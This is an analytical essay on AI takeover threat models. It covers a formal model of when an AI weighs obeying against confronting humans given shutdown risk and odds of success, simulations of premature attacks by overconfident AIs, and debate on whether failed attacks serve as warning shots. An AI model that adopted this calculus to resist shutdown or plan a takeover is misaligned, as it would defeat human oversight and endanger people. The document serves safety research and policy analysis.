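An AI with rights could spend its wealth on preparing for war. Salib and Goldstein consider this risk but expect the good effect of rights to be larger. Whether it is depends on how much the wealth improves the AI's odds of winning. If rights raised the value of its lawful future from 10 to 40 and its best chance of winning from 25 to 35 per cent, the AI would trade instead of attacking. If its chance of winning rose to 50 per cent, it would still attack, and would be more likely to win.

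### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that doesn't mind harming people would rather fight than obey. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs. It values each period's reward at *γ* times that of the period before, so a patient AI has a *γ* close to 1. While it obeys, humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can instead confront them, which costs it *C* and one period's reward but makes it safe for ever. Adding up the rewards gives

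value of obeying = 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

value of confronting = *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 1 per cent, obeying is worth 50.25 periods of reward and confronting is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore fights if *C* is below 48.75. A less patient AI, with *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, fights only if *C* is below about 3.7.

Saklakov then adds a human authority that can trust the AI or shut it down first. If both sides know the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, peace cannot be stable, because people who expect a betrayal will act before it happens. Peace can be stable if the AI would lose by fighting.

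Much of this follows from assuming that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, that the AI is shut down if it fails, and that fighting has no other downside. With *γ* = 0.99, the AI should fight only if 99*s* exceeds the value of obeying.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
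| 50% | 2% |

So this AI, facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, would fight only if it were more likely than not to win. An extremely patient AI (*γ* = 0.9999) facing the same risk would fight even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

The model also assumes that the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before, which makes the model too reassuring. The AI gains only safety from shutdown, so if humans never shut it down, it never fights, even though it is sure to win. If control of the world raised its reward tenfold, the 51 per cent in the table would fall to about 5 per cent.

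The model also can't predict when an AI would attack. In it, the AI's chance of success and its losses from fighting never change, so the AI should fight at once or not at all. Saklakov acknowledges that an AI that grew stronger over time would need a more complex analysis. The second part requires people to know an AI's incentives, which they wouldn't. Saklakov argues that checking those incentives could be too hard for any practical computer. People who can't check them might trust an AI that is waiting to attack, or shut down one that would never have attacked.

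As the table shows, vigilance through frequent shutdowns makes an AI willing to fight at lower odds of winning, because the AI then gains less by obeying. In the earlier example, vigilance still helped because it stopped the AI from waiting until it was strong. Shutting down only the AIs that misbehave would keep that benefit without giving the others a reason to fight.

### Attacks that come too early

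An AI has to estimate its own chance of winning, and some will get it wrong. titotal argues that the first attack will therefore probably come from an overconfident AI, fail, and alert everyone. In titotal's simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each need ten years to prepare, and their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack typically comes after about four years, because the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first.

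In a second simulation, developers release the AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years for the earliest models to one year for the latest, and later models also estimate that time more accurately. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that needed another 7.6 years of preparation. In some versions competent AIs strike first, when ability improves quickly and the early models aren't too far wrong about how long they need.

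The result depends on many independent guesses. If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none of them attacks early is about one in a thousand with ten AIs, one in eight with three, and one in two with a single AI. A thousand copies of the same model might all make the same guess, and so count as one. The simulations also leave out AIs that allow for their own errors and wait until they are nearly certain, though an AI that waits risks being replaced.

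A failed attack would help people only if they responded well. titotal expects a strong reaction, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident, which held back nuclear power. Australia was planning a crackdown on AI within months of the Medicare breach, which did little direct harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt, so any warning would come from a much weaker system and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, companies might say they needed to build a better AI to defend against the next pandemic. Covid-19 made everyone aware of pandemics, and some experts suspected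 a laboratory leak, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous largely continued. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which considers possible pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks, also finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

These arguments are compatible with titotal's, because a disaster can cause great alarm and still lead to the wrong policy. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the United States responded to the 2001 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They infer that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials already had a ban prepared.

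Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts that people could use them to stop a takeover. In Cold Takes, he compares the situation to a revolution. There are usually signs of trouble beforehand, but people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

A failed attack could give other AIs that signal. It would also lead people to search for hidden AIs. In the first table, that search might raise the yearly risk from 5 to 60 per cent and make an immediate attack the best choice for every hidden AI. Each would be attacking years too early, but if ten attacked at once, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of winning, the chance that at least one would win is 40 per cent. If each had a chance of one in a thousand, it would be only 1 per cent. So early attacks are useful warnings only while the attackers are still very weak.
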